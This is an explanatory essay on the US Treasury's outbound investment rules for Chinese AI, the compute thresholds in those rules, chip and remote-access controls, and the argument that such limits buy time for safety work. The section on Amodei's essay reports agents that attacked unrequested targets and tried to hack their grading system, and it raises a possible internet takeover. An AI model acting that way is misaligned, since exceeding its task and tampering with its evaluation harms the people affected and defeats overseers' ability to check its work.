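# The US Treasury's outbound investment program in arguments about AI safety and compute governance

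## What does the Treasury program restrict, and how does it differ from chip controls?

The Outbound Investment Security Program (the outbound program) is a set of US Treasury rules that bans Americans from making some investments in foreign technology companies and requires them to notify the government of others. It took effect on 2 January 2025 and covers investments in companies with ties to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or artificial intelligence. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed replacing these rules with much broader ones that would ban Americans from making most private investments in Chinese developers of any kind of AI.

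The program comes up in debates about AI safety because it might affect both the pace of Chinese AI and relations between the two leading AI countries. Slowing Chinese developers might give American developers more time to make their systems safe, or the restrictions might entrench a race in which neither side feels able to be careful. Most of that debate, however, concerns chip controls, which are a separate policy run by a different department. An argument about chip controls does not apply to investment restrictions without further reasoning.

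### The gap the program was meant to fill

The US government already had two ways of guarding sensitive technology. Export controls require a license to send certain goods, software or technical data abroad. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. A California venture fund that wired money to an AI start-up in Beijing generally fell outside both, because no controlled item left the country and no foreigner bought an American business. The Congressional Research Service (2024) records that some members of Congress saw gaps in both systems. Its later *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* traces congressional interest in outbound investment to 2016 and lists the transfer of American know-how among the concerns.

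Executive Order 14105, which President Joe Biden signed on 9 August 2023, treats American investment as a source of more than money, which China already has in plenty. It refers to "intangible benefits" that often come with the investment: standing and prominence, managerial help, networks of investors and talent, access to markets, and an easier path to further financing. When a famous Silicon Valley firm leads a funding round, for example, engineers and other investors take the start-up more seriously. A partner who joins the board may help it hire a chief scientist or find its first foreign customers. Investors can provide all of this without transferring any item that an export official could put on a control list.

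Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, similarly told Associated Press reporters Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military technology as surely as a transfer of technology can (*US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, 2026). His argument is a principle rather than a measurement, but it explains why the rules are strictest for investors who get closely involved with a company and light for those who only hold its shares.

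### One deal under the 2025 rule

Suppose a venture fund in California wants to buy $5 million of shares in a private Shenzhen start-up whose AI models control warehouse robots.

The fund is a US person, a category that covers US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, entities organized under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. The fund could not avoid the rules by investing through a foreign subsidiary, because a US parent must report its subsidiary's notifiable deals and take all reasonable steps to prevent banned ones. An American partner at a Singapore fund also could not knowingly direct a banned deal for that fund. But a Singapore fund with no American owner or decision-maker is free to invest.

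The start-up must also be a covered foreign person, meaning it has a tie to a listed country and engages in a listed technology. The robot company meets both conditions, whereas a Shenzhen restaurant chain lacks the technology and a Toronto AI laboratory lacks the tie to a listed country. Registering in the Cayman Islands would not necessarily exempt the company, since the rule also covers a holding company anywhere that gets more than half of its revenue or net income from such Chinese businesses, or incurs more than half of its capital spending or operating costs through them. Investors have to determine all this themselves, and a fund that doesn't make reasonable inquiries cannot count on ignorance as a defense.

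Covered transactions include buying shares, forming joint ventures, starting new operations in China, making loans that can convert into shares, and taking some stakes in foreign funds that invest in covered companies. Selling software or licensing a patent to a start-up is not an investment, so the outbound program would not apply, though export controls might.

Whether the fund may go ahead depends partly on the technology. The 2025 rule bans nearly every covered deal in quantum technology, as the law firm WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains, while in semiconductors and AI it bans some deals and requires notice of others. For AI, the choice between a ban and notice depends on the system's intended use and, for some systems, on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.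 The deal would be banned if the system were meant only for military use. Control of robots is among the uses that require notice, so the California fund can close its deal without the Treasury's permission and then has 30 days to report it.

Several exceptions could have exempted the deal. If the start-up had been listed on a stock exchange, the fund could have bought its shares, provided it took no board seat or other rights beyond the usual protections for minority shareholders. An American who commits $2 million or less as a limited partner (an outside investor with no hand in running the fund) is also exempt, as is one who obtains a binding assurance that the fund will not put the money into a banned deal. A pension fund can therefore hold a very large position in a listed Chinese technology company, while a venture partner may not put a small sum into a private one. This makes more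 sense if the aim is to withhold the attention and contacts that the 2023 order describes than if it is to deny Chinese firms capital.

Lawyers sometimes call the program "reverse CFIUS", as in the title of Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), but the nickname is misleading about procedure. CFIUS examines deals one at a time and can clear them, sometimes with conditions. The outbound program has no such review, so investors decide for themselves which tier a deal belongs in and bear the risk of being wrong. An investor can get individual relief from a ban only through a national interest exemption. Congress has since told the Treasury to offer advisory opinions on how to interpret the regulations, but Skadden expects those opinions to be narrow and limited.

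### From executive order to statute

The Treasury issued its final regulations under the Biden order on 28 October 2024, and they took effect the following January. They rested on a national emergency that the president has to renew every year, so a later president could have let the program lapse. Congress changed that with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defense bill. The act added the program to the Defense Production Act. It also required new regulations within 450 days, as the law firm White & Case notes in *NDAA for FY 2026 and the impending changes*.

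The Treasury published its proposal on 22 October 2026. Comments are due by 7 December, and the final rule by 13 March 2027. Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official, described the proposal to Wiseman and Tang as the first step in a fairly long process, but the COINS Act leaves only about three months between the close of comments and the deadline. That schedule is tight but not unrealistic, since the Treasury took about four months to turn its earlier proposal into a rule, according to the dates in WilmerHale (2024), and has nearly five this time. The 2025 rule stays in force until the Treasury finishes. The new proposal is not retroactive, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

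| | 2025 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | The same, plus Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia |
| Sectors | Semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum technology, AI | The same, plus supercomputing, hypersonic systems and biotechnology |
| AI deals | Ban, notice or neither, depending on use and training compute | Ban on investing in developers of any "SI system" |
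| Tie to a listed country | Location, or ownership of at least 50 percent | Location, ownership of at least 50 percent, or control by other means |

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The proposal uses the term for AI systems of any capability, which would seem to include a modest program that sorts photographs. In AI safety, by contrast, a superintelligence is a system far beyond human ability. The proposal would bar the California fund from making a deal that it could previously make and report afterward.

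Congress required the Treasury to add the new countries, supercomputing and hypersonics. The Treasury itself chose to add biotechnology, using a power in the Act to add further sectors. The proposed biotechnology ban extends well beyond weapons to vaccines, gene therapies, biofuels and brain-computer interfaces. *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment* (2026), from the trade publication Inside BCI, points out that the ban would cover headsets that read brain activity through the scalp as well as implants. The Treasury concedes that such limits could create public health risks and has asked for comments on how to target the limits. *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), from the research firm Rhodium Group, calls the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that has mostly taken a relaxed approach to technology controls.

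The proposal would also tie the program to lists that other parts of the government keep. A deal that would otherwise need only a notice would become illegal if the target appeared on the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies or on a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies of concern. The 1260H list grew to nearly 200 entities with the Pentagon's update of 8 June 2026, the law firm Faegre Drinker reports in *The Intel Report* (2026). The Treasury does not plan, for now, to publish its own list, so a company's absence from the Pentagon's list would not establish whether an American may invest in it.

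Accounts of the proposal disagree about small deals. Wiseman and Tang write that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000. According to Inside BCI, the $50,000 minimum exempts only deals in the notice tier, and a ban would apply to direct investments of any size. Inside BCI's version is probably right, because it is more specific and better fits the reasoning of the 2023 order, since a well-connected individual can give a start-up a lot of help while investing very little money. But the answer depends on the definitions in the regulation itself, and neither press account is a safe basis for making a small investment in a Chinese AI company.

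### The record so far

The US Treasury reports in the preamble to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) that it received about 100 notifications in roughly 21 months. They came from venture firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals, and concerned semiconductors and AI. The figure is hard to interpret because it counts only deals that investors were allowed to make and chose to report. It omits deals that investors dropped because of the ban and deals that should have been reported but were not. The Treasury writes that it has been watching such unreported deals, as well as potentially banned ones.

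The program's resources are modest. Congress authorized up to $150 million for it, but Skadden put the Treasury's funding request in January 2026 at less than $10 million, with authority to hire seven civilians.

*US Outbound Investment Enforcement Is Now Live* (2025), from the law firm Cooley, warned that the Treasury was pursuing possible violations. The first civil penalty came 14 months later. The Treasury's enforcement page lists a $200,000 penalty against Amidi, LLC, the parent of Plug and Play Tech Center. In April 2025, a Chinese fund that Amidi controls invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a private AI and robotics company in Shanghai, and Amidi did not notify the Treasury. The Treasury imposed the penalty in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty*.

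The rule applied to a Chinese fund's investment in Noematrix, a Chinese company, because an American company, Amidi, controlled the fund. The investment was legal, but Amidi failed to file a required form and was fined $200,000, more than twice the value of the deal. The maximum penalty, updated in the US Treasury's *Notice on Penalty Inflation Adjustments for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025), is the larger of twice the transaction's value or a fixed sum. Only the fixed sum could have allowed a $200,000 fine on an investment this small, so small investors can face proportionally heavier penalties than large investors. According to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), the Treasury found the deal through its own market monitoring, so it can detect at least some unreported deals. The 2026 proposal would almost certainly ban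 the same investment, since Noematrix develops AI.

### How chip controls differ

Chip controls are the Commerce Department's export rules on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. They matter to AI safety mainly through compute governance, the idea of steering AI development by monitoring, allocating or limiting computing power. Training a leading model takes many specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, so a government that controls their supply has some influence over who can train such models and when.

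The outbound program restricts the relationship between an investor and a company. It stops Americans from buying stakes in Chinese AI developers, and so from taking the board seats or making the introductions that often follow, but it does not stop those developers from buying chips. Chip controls can keep advanced processors out of a Chinese data center regardless of who owns it, but they do not prevent an American from financing it. The division is imperfect, because the Commerce Department also restricts some hands-on work by Americans at advanced Chinese chip factories. The two programs reinforce each other most directly in semiconductors, where a Chinese chipmaker may lose access to both foreign equipment and American investors.

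The outbound program and chip controls also bind different people. The outbound program binds US persons, who also answer for the foreign entities they control. A Saudi or Chinese investor has no duties under it and may replace an American who withdraws, which is known as backfill. Chip controls apply to the product, so a Malaysian distributor that resells an American chip to China can break US law without having any American owner. They also cover some chips that foreign factories make with American technology. This makes it harder for foreign sellers to replace American chip sellers than for foreign investors to replace American investors.

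Commerce can also license individual sales, which lets it loosen or tighten the flow of chips without rewriting its rules. The Treasury's only comparable tool is the national-interest exemption. The two programs are also at different stages of enforcement. The think tank CSIS, in *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, describes fines for export violations as rising, whereas the Treasury has announced one penalty under the outbound program, for a missing notice.

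Much of the case for chip controls as a safety measure rests on the scarcity of chips. That reasoning extends to investment only if a Chinese developer would have spent the lost American money on computing power and could not raise the same sum elsewhere. Losing American advice and contacts might also slow a company, but for reasons that have little to do with compute.

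## Why did the rule count training compute, and why does the Treasury propose to stop?

The outbound program restricts investment, but the 2025 rule also requires investors to find out roughly how much computing power was used to train a company's models and what the models are for. The 2026 proposal would make both facts irrelevant.

### The tests in the 2025 rule

The preamble to the 2025 rule, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), sets out some tests based on training compute and others based on use, and meeting any one of them is enough.

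| Result | Training compute | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Above 10^25 operations, or above 10^24 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data | Designed exclusively, or intended by the developer, for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use |
| Notice | Above 10^23 operations | Designed for those same uses, though not exclusively, or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots |

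The rule does not cover a system that meets none of these tests. For example, an American could fund a Shanghai start-up that trains a small model to grade homework and would not have to tell the Treasury.

The use tests are hard to apply. A system designed partly for military use requires only a notice, while one that the developer *intends* for military use triggers the ban, and it is hard to see how a company could design a system partly for military use without intending that use. The US-China Business Council (USCBC 2024) asked the Treasury to clarify "intended use" and "exclusive use", give examples of banned deals and publish technical criteria based on facts. The Treasury declined to define "design". It suggested that investors look at who funds the developer, who its customers are, how far it has customized the model, how the model performs in tests and what data went into the model.

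Compute gave investors a more definite test than design intent. The Treasury pointed out that when a company was above the compute threshold, an investor would sometimes not have to judge design intent, because the deal would need a notice whatever the intent.

### How the Treasury chose the numbers

The Treasury's draft of June 2024 listed three possible thresholds for notices (10^23, 10^24 or 10^25) and three for the general ban (10^24, 10^25 or 10^26). The final rule set the thresholds at 10^23 for notices and 10^25 for the ban.

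The Treasury chose 10^23 after looking at how many publicly known Chinese models it would cover, and described it as the lower end of the compute used to train the large-scale models released by then. For the ban, it compared the models trained at each level and judged that 10^25 covered a number of Chinese models with implications for national security. It therefore based the thresholds on the models that existed in 2024, not on an amount of compute at which a model becomes dangerous, which probably nobody could have identified.

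The Treasury also wanted to be consistent with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used training compute to decide which developers had to report to the government. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, 18 days after the outbound rules took effect.

Several commenters, whom the preamble does not name, had asked for a ban threshold of 10^26. They argued that it would better target systems that pose acute threats and would match the general threshold in Biden's order. One noted that some widely available commercial models had already used 10^25 operations. Nobody expressed a preference among the three options for notices.

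Comments on the lower threshold for biological models were more varied. One commenter supported 10^24, another wanted separate regulations for biological data, and a third wanted the Treasury to require notice of these investments instead of banning them, arguing that the link between training compute and biological risk was inconclusive. The Treasury kept the ban.

One commenter proposed restricting investment connected with the computing clusters needed to train frontier AI, using criteria such as network speed and maximum computing capacity. This would have brought the program closer to compute governance. The Treasury replied that it needed more time to avoid affecting clusters used for ordinary commercial purposes, but would consider something similar later. The 2026 proposal covers some of the hardware involved. According to Rhodium Group, it would ban investment in optical components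 for AI data centers and require notification of investment in high-performance interconnects.

The Treasury expected its compute thresholds to become outdated. The 2025 rule requires the secretary to reassess them periodically and update them by public notice, so the Treasury could have kept the tiers and changed the thresholds.

### DeepSeek-V3 under the compute test

DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how the test works. A common approximation for training compute is six operations per parameter for every token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Roughly two of the six operations are used to make a prediction, and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

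DeepSeek's technical report gives V3 a total of 671 billion parameters, but the model uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The smaller number is the relevant one. The company trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the calculation is:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek V3's training compute was about 33 times the notice threshold and a third of the ban threshold. On compute alone, an American investment in DeepSeek would have required only a notice, although a military use or a place on certain government lists could still have led to a ban. If the Treasury had set the ban threshold at 10^24, V3 would have exceeded it.

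According to the same report, DeepSeek's main training run used about 2.66 million hours of processor time on Nvidia H800 chips. If the run took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, roughly a third of the H800's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. That rate is believable for a large training run, so the estimate is unlikely to be far off.

Some stronger Chinese models that followed V3 in 2025 fall in the same band, according to figures their developers published.

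| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B (April 2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |

None of these would have triggered the ban through compute. All three use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates a small part of the network at a time and so gets more out of each operation. The threshold was meant to pick out the most worrying Chinese developers, but within months it missed some of the best-known ones.

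### Is training compute a good test?

The argument for compute thresholds is mostly practical. Developers can calculate training compute, it tends to rise with a model's cost and general ability, and regulators can apply a threshold without predicting how the model will be used. One commenter on the Treasury's draft considered compute easier to administer than other criteria, despite its limits. Other governments also use compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat 10^23 operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

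In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute as an initial filter for identifying models that deserve closer attention, but not as the sole basis for deciding what to do about them. By that standard, the notice threshold was a reasonable use of compute, but the ban threshold was harder to defend because crossing it triggered the ban without any closer look at the model.

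Thresholds are also meant to spare small developers, but a threshold of 10^23 can still cover them. A model with only 1.1 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, reaches that level if its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens. Start-ups that adapt someone else's model may also be covered, because the 2025 rule treats a "substantive" modification as development, and gives the removal of safeguards from another company's AI model as an example. The rule exempts fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) that a company does strictly for internal, non-commercial purposes, except for sensitive uses. That exemption would hardly be necessary unless some commercial fine-tuning counted as development. Investing in a ten-person company that sells a modified version of V3 might therefore require a notice, even if the company had spent very little on compute itself.

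The more serious problem is that developers can get more capability from the same number of operations every year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate had continued, a model that took 10^25 operations to train when the outbound program began could have been matched with about 1.5 × 10^24 by the time of the 2026 proposal. A developer could therefore move from the ban tier to the notice tier without making its models any worse.

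Training after the main run makes the count even less informative. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, mainly by rewarding it for correct answers. According to the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, this took about 147,000 hours of chip time, roughly 5 percent of what V3 needed. On a 2024 mathematics competition, R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems and V3 solved 39.2 percent. The extra training adds little to the total, and a count of training operations leaves out the additional compute R1 uses for each answer.

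DeepSeek then used 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, to train smaller models, a technique called distillation. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on the same competition. The training compute counted for that model does not include the compute used to train R1. Distillation is less of a problem for the notice tier, because the smaller model was built on an Alibaba model whose training compute was already well above 10^23 operations.

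An investor may not know the figure anyway. DeepSeek published its parameter and token counts, but a private start-up need not, and the investor then has to rely on the company's assurances or on an estimate from its chips and training time. A start-up may also train a model above 10^25 after an American fund has bought a note that will later convert into shares. The 2025 rule treats the conversion as a new transaction, so the fund could be barred from converting a note it bought legally. Commenters raised this problem, and the Treasury advised investors to get contractual assurances about a company's future activities.

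An EU-style law that places duties on developers mostly avoids this last difficulty, because a developer knows what it has trained. The Treasury's rule puts the burden on the investor, who may own only 2 percent of the company and not know what it has trained.

### A ban on investing in developers of any "SI system"

The 2026 proposal drops the AI tests and, according to WilmerHale, replaces the current mix of bans and notification requirements with a flat ban. The "SI" in "SI system" comes from Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*.

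Rhodium Group reads the definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including software agents, humanoid and industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. The 2025 rule had left "control of robotic systems" undefined. Under the proposal, investors would no longer need to interpret that phrase, because they would be barred from investing in any robot maker that develops its own AI, whatever its robots did.

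The US Treasury bases the proposal as a whole on Congress's view that limits on investment in dual-use technology are needed because such technology helps foreign adversaries modernize their militaries, run surveillance states and abuse human rights. That is a reason to restrict some AI investment, but it does not explain why a company with a homework grader should face the same ban as one with a frontier model. The COINS Act does not seem to have forced the change either, since the Treasury's announcement, reprinted as *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), describes the law as authorizing the secretary to set technical parameters for both banned and notifiable AI.

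Rhodium Group explains the change more specifically, as recognition that AI is advancing too fast for any single benchmark to distinguish advanced models. The 2025 models in the table above fit that explanation well, but they also fit a less drastic remedy, lowering the ban threshold to 10^24 and leaving smaller developers in the notice tier. The Treasury would have had to revise that threshold regularly, and investors would still have had to find out how much compute was used in training. A flat ban avoids both problems but covers a great many companies that have no plausible bearing on national security.

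The Treasury had argued for a narrower approach in 2024, when it told a commenter that AI applications below the thresholds and outside the listed uses faced no restrictions. It rejected the same commenter's proposal to license individual deals as too slow and expensive. If the final rule keeps the flat ban, the lack of routine licensing will matter much more than it does now.

### Where the program fits in compute governance

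In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues describe three things governments can do with compute. Governments can use it to learn who is developing and using AI (visibility), influence who gets computing power (allocation), and stop or punish forbidden uses (enforcement). Sastry and colleagues argue that compute suits these purposes because large amounts are detectable, governments can deny access to it, its quantity is measurable, and few companies make the best chips.

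The outbound program's notices give the government some information about who is training what. In 2024 the Treasury expected to use them to identify trends and capital flows in each sector and to inform later policy. A notice also has to describe the technology and the company, so the government learns from one filed because of the 10^23 test that a particular Chinese developer has reached that scale. This information is patchy, since it arrives only when an American invests and the Treasury has received only about 100 notices for AI and semiconductors combined. Under the 2026 proposal, the government would lose most of it for AI, because Americans would have few legal deals left to report.

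The bans resemble allocating compute, except that they allocate capital. Capital is as easy to count as compute but much harder to withhold. To enforce the bans, the Treasury can fine the American investor, but it cannot stop a training run.

Few compute governance proposals give investment a role. The COINS Act and the 2026 proposal are designed to, as is the administration's America First Investment Policy of February 2025. *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* recounts that this policy told the Treasury to consider extending its restrictions to biotechnology. Two other proposals depend instead on chips, which can be found and counted. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, relies on verifying the location of exported chips. A draft international agreement that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published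 in November 2025 would cap training runs at 10^24 operations, fewer than were used to train DeepSeek-V3, and would check compliance by monitoring chips.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Treasury is still interested in compute. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on renting advanced chips over the internet. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule is an export control, like the chip controls, and does not restrict investment.

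Before the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Chinese company that could not import advanced American chips might still rent them in a third country. The bureau's rule now requires a license to send such chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the sender knows the data center will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau will consider applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt.

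Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, those chips would need about four days to reach 10^23 operations, four months to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 and slightly more than a year to reach 10^25. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model like DeepSeek-V3 while staying under the limit, though it would take months.

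The rule took effect on 19 November. It also applies when a data center takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips, and centers that were already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a license. A broader license requirement covers five countries where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), but it excludes American companies that meet reporting conditions.

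In October, Rhodium Group wondered whether Commerce would follow the Treasury in abandoning compute thresholds. So far, Commerce has done so only in part. Its November rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era framework that Commerce never enforced. This removes a control on the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but the November rule also adds a threshold for hardware capacity.

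Capacity is probably the better measure. A data center operator knows which chips it owns and which customers rent them, whereas an investor may have to guess at a start-up's training history. A limit on capacity also applies whether the customer is training a model, improving it afterward or running it, so it covers the work that made R1 so much better than V3. The main weakness of such a limit is that a customer can divide its work among operators. The rule adds together the capacity of linked data centers that share resources as a single system, but a Chinese company that rents 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators would appear to stay below the limit. That arrangement would be awkward for one large training run, which needs fast connections between chips, but adequate for answering users' questions.

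## Does restricting investment buy time for AI safety?

Investment restrictions might help AI safety by buying time. The argument has three premises:

1. The restrictions slow Chinese AI developers.
2. A larger American lead lets American developers slow down without Chinese developers overtaking them.
3. American developers do slow down, and use the time to make their systems safer.

If any of these is false, the restrictions would not buy time for safety, though they could still have other benefits, such as keeping American expertise away from the Chinese military. The most detailed versions of the argument are about chips, and few of them also cover investment.

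### Amodei's case for slowing down

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, is the fullest recent statement of the case for slowing AI development. Amodei gives two reasons. First, AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026 because AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. Second, in an incident that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system that was grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

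Amodei wants an extra "year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, mainly for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because models could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so researchers had little to study. Today's models go wrong in ways that researchers can examine and learn to prevent. The extra time would also let the public debate how society should use AI. Companies would keep training models but take long enough to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

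As Bauschard (2026) recounts in *The Race to What?*, Amodei thinks democracies can slow AI development only by the length of their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. On that view, each month that the United States delays Chinese developers lets American developers spend another month on safety.

Amodei's proposals for protecting the lead focus on hardware. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), his September essay asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes of "holding the line on export controls" and backs three bills, which *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. All three deal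 with chips or the machines that make them, and none would restrict investment.

That emphasis is consistent with earlier Senate testimony by Anthropic's Chhabra (2025), who called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Someone who accepts Amodei's argument could still favor investment limits, but the limits would help only to the extent that they slow Chinese developers.

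Stephen Clare's *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* (2022), an early attempt to weigh such policies against existential risk, also concerned chips. Clare posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, as poppinfresh, a week after the Biden administration announced its first sweeping chip controls. Clare was unsure whether the controls would slow Chinese AI for years or decades, but did not conclude that they made the world safer, because they might raise the chance of war, hamper cooperation on other global risks, or push China to build a powerful AI industry of its own. One commenter, aogara, guessed that the controls would slow China by a few years, but pointed out that the United States would lose some leverage because it could no longer offer chips in return for safety standards.

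Clare could at least assume that the chip controls would slow China considerably. With investment, even that is in doubt.

### Who pays for Chinese AI?

The standard count of American investment in Chinese AI comes from a 2023 study by Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In commercial data on investment deals from 2015 to 2021, they found 401 deals with at least one American investor, about 17 percent of all investments in Chinese AI companies. These deals involved 167 American investors and were worth $40.2 billion in total, or 37 percent of the money that Chinese AI companies raised.

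The 37 percent figure counts the full value of every deal that included an American investor. If an American fund put $5 million into a $100 million round, the whole $100 million went into the total. The data did not show how much each investor paid, but the American share was lower than 37 percent, perhaps much lower.

The study is also history by now. It ends before the release of ChatGPT, and before DeepSeek and Moonshot AI existed. The money behind Chinese AI has since come from several other places:

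- **Parent companies.** DeepSeek grew up on money from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, which is more than the value of all the deals with American participants that CSET counted over seven.
- **The state.** China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan in January 2025, and several city governments have bought stakes in the developer Zhipu.
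- **Stock listings.** Zhipu and its rival MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised more than $500 million each.

These figures do not include the current American share, but they make it hard to believe that a leading Chinese developer would run out of money without American venture funds. A developer that goes public can also regain some American capital because the 2025 rule exempts listed shares.

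CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang, as saying in 2024 that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. DeepSeek is unusual because few start-ups have a hedge fund behind them. Still, the remark is evidence about the kind of company that any argument about frontier AI has to address.

### Expertise and contacts

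Supporters of investment limits can accept nearly all of this. In *Outbound Investment Controls in a U.S. Economic Security Strategy*, Kilcrease (2024) told a congressional commission that China has ample capital and that other investors can easily replace passive American money. Kilcrease wanted the rules to focus on "smart money", which brings intangible benefits like those the 2023 order describes. In Kilcrease's example, the operators of a chip factory need technology, but they also have to manage complex supply chains, keep skilled workers and survive in a cutthroat market, all of which American firms are good at.

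Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics agreed that capital was interchangeable, but told Schneider and Hauser in an interview in *Outbound Investment Controls* (2023) that he had seen no rigorous argument that American know-how and networks gave Chinese firms a huge boost. He thought a Chinese investor who had spent years at an American venture firm might offer much the same help. Schneider replied that the firms' "revealed preference" suggested otherwise, since the hottest Chinese start-ups kept taking American money even as Beijing pushed for self-reliance.

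Schneider's reply shows that the start-ups were getting something they wanted, though it could have been a higher valuation or an easier route to an American stock listing. Investors like Chorzempa's hypothetical one have become quite common. Sequoia Capital announced in 2023 that it would split off its Chinese business, which now operates as HongShan. Its partners kept their knowledge of how to build companies after the split.

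American expertise probably helps some young Chinese companies, but it is less likely to matter to Alibaba or DeepSeek, which already have customers, engineers and a reputation. The timing is also a problem, because Amodei is worried about the next year or two, whereas a new Beijing start-up that loses a good mentor to a ban in 2027 might be weaker in 2030.

### Will other investors fill the gap?

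*Comments on Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies* (Bauerle Danzman, Fist and colleagues, 2024) welcomed the Treasury's 2024 draft but warned of a "high risk of backfilling of capital and associated benefits" from other economies if the United States acted alone. Tim Fist has also written about governing AI through chips, so the group is among the few to bring together that subject and outbound investment. The comment supports investment limits as a way to hold back China's military modernization, intelligence and surveillance, and does not present them as a way to gain time for safety research.

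The group had found foreign officials highly skeptical about adopting similar programs. Some said their economies had less need for restrictions because they had no large venture capital base. If they were right, backfill would also be limited, because a country with few venture investors cannot easily replace the mentoring an American fund provides. It could still send money through sovereign wealth funds or large companies. Bauerle Danzman and colleagues suggested that allies might find it simpler to monitor corporate investment, where disclosure is better, than to copy the American approach.

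Chinese investors are the more obvious replacement, and no agreement among American allies would bind them.

### How long a delay?

A simple calculation shows how these factors combine. The two shares in it are assumed for illustration, since nobody has good figures for either.

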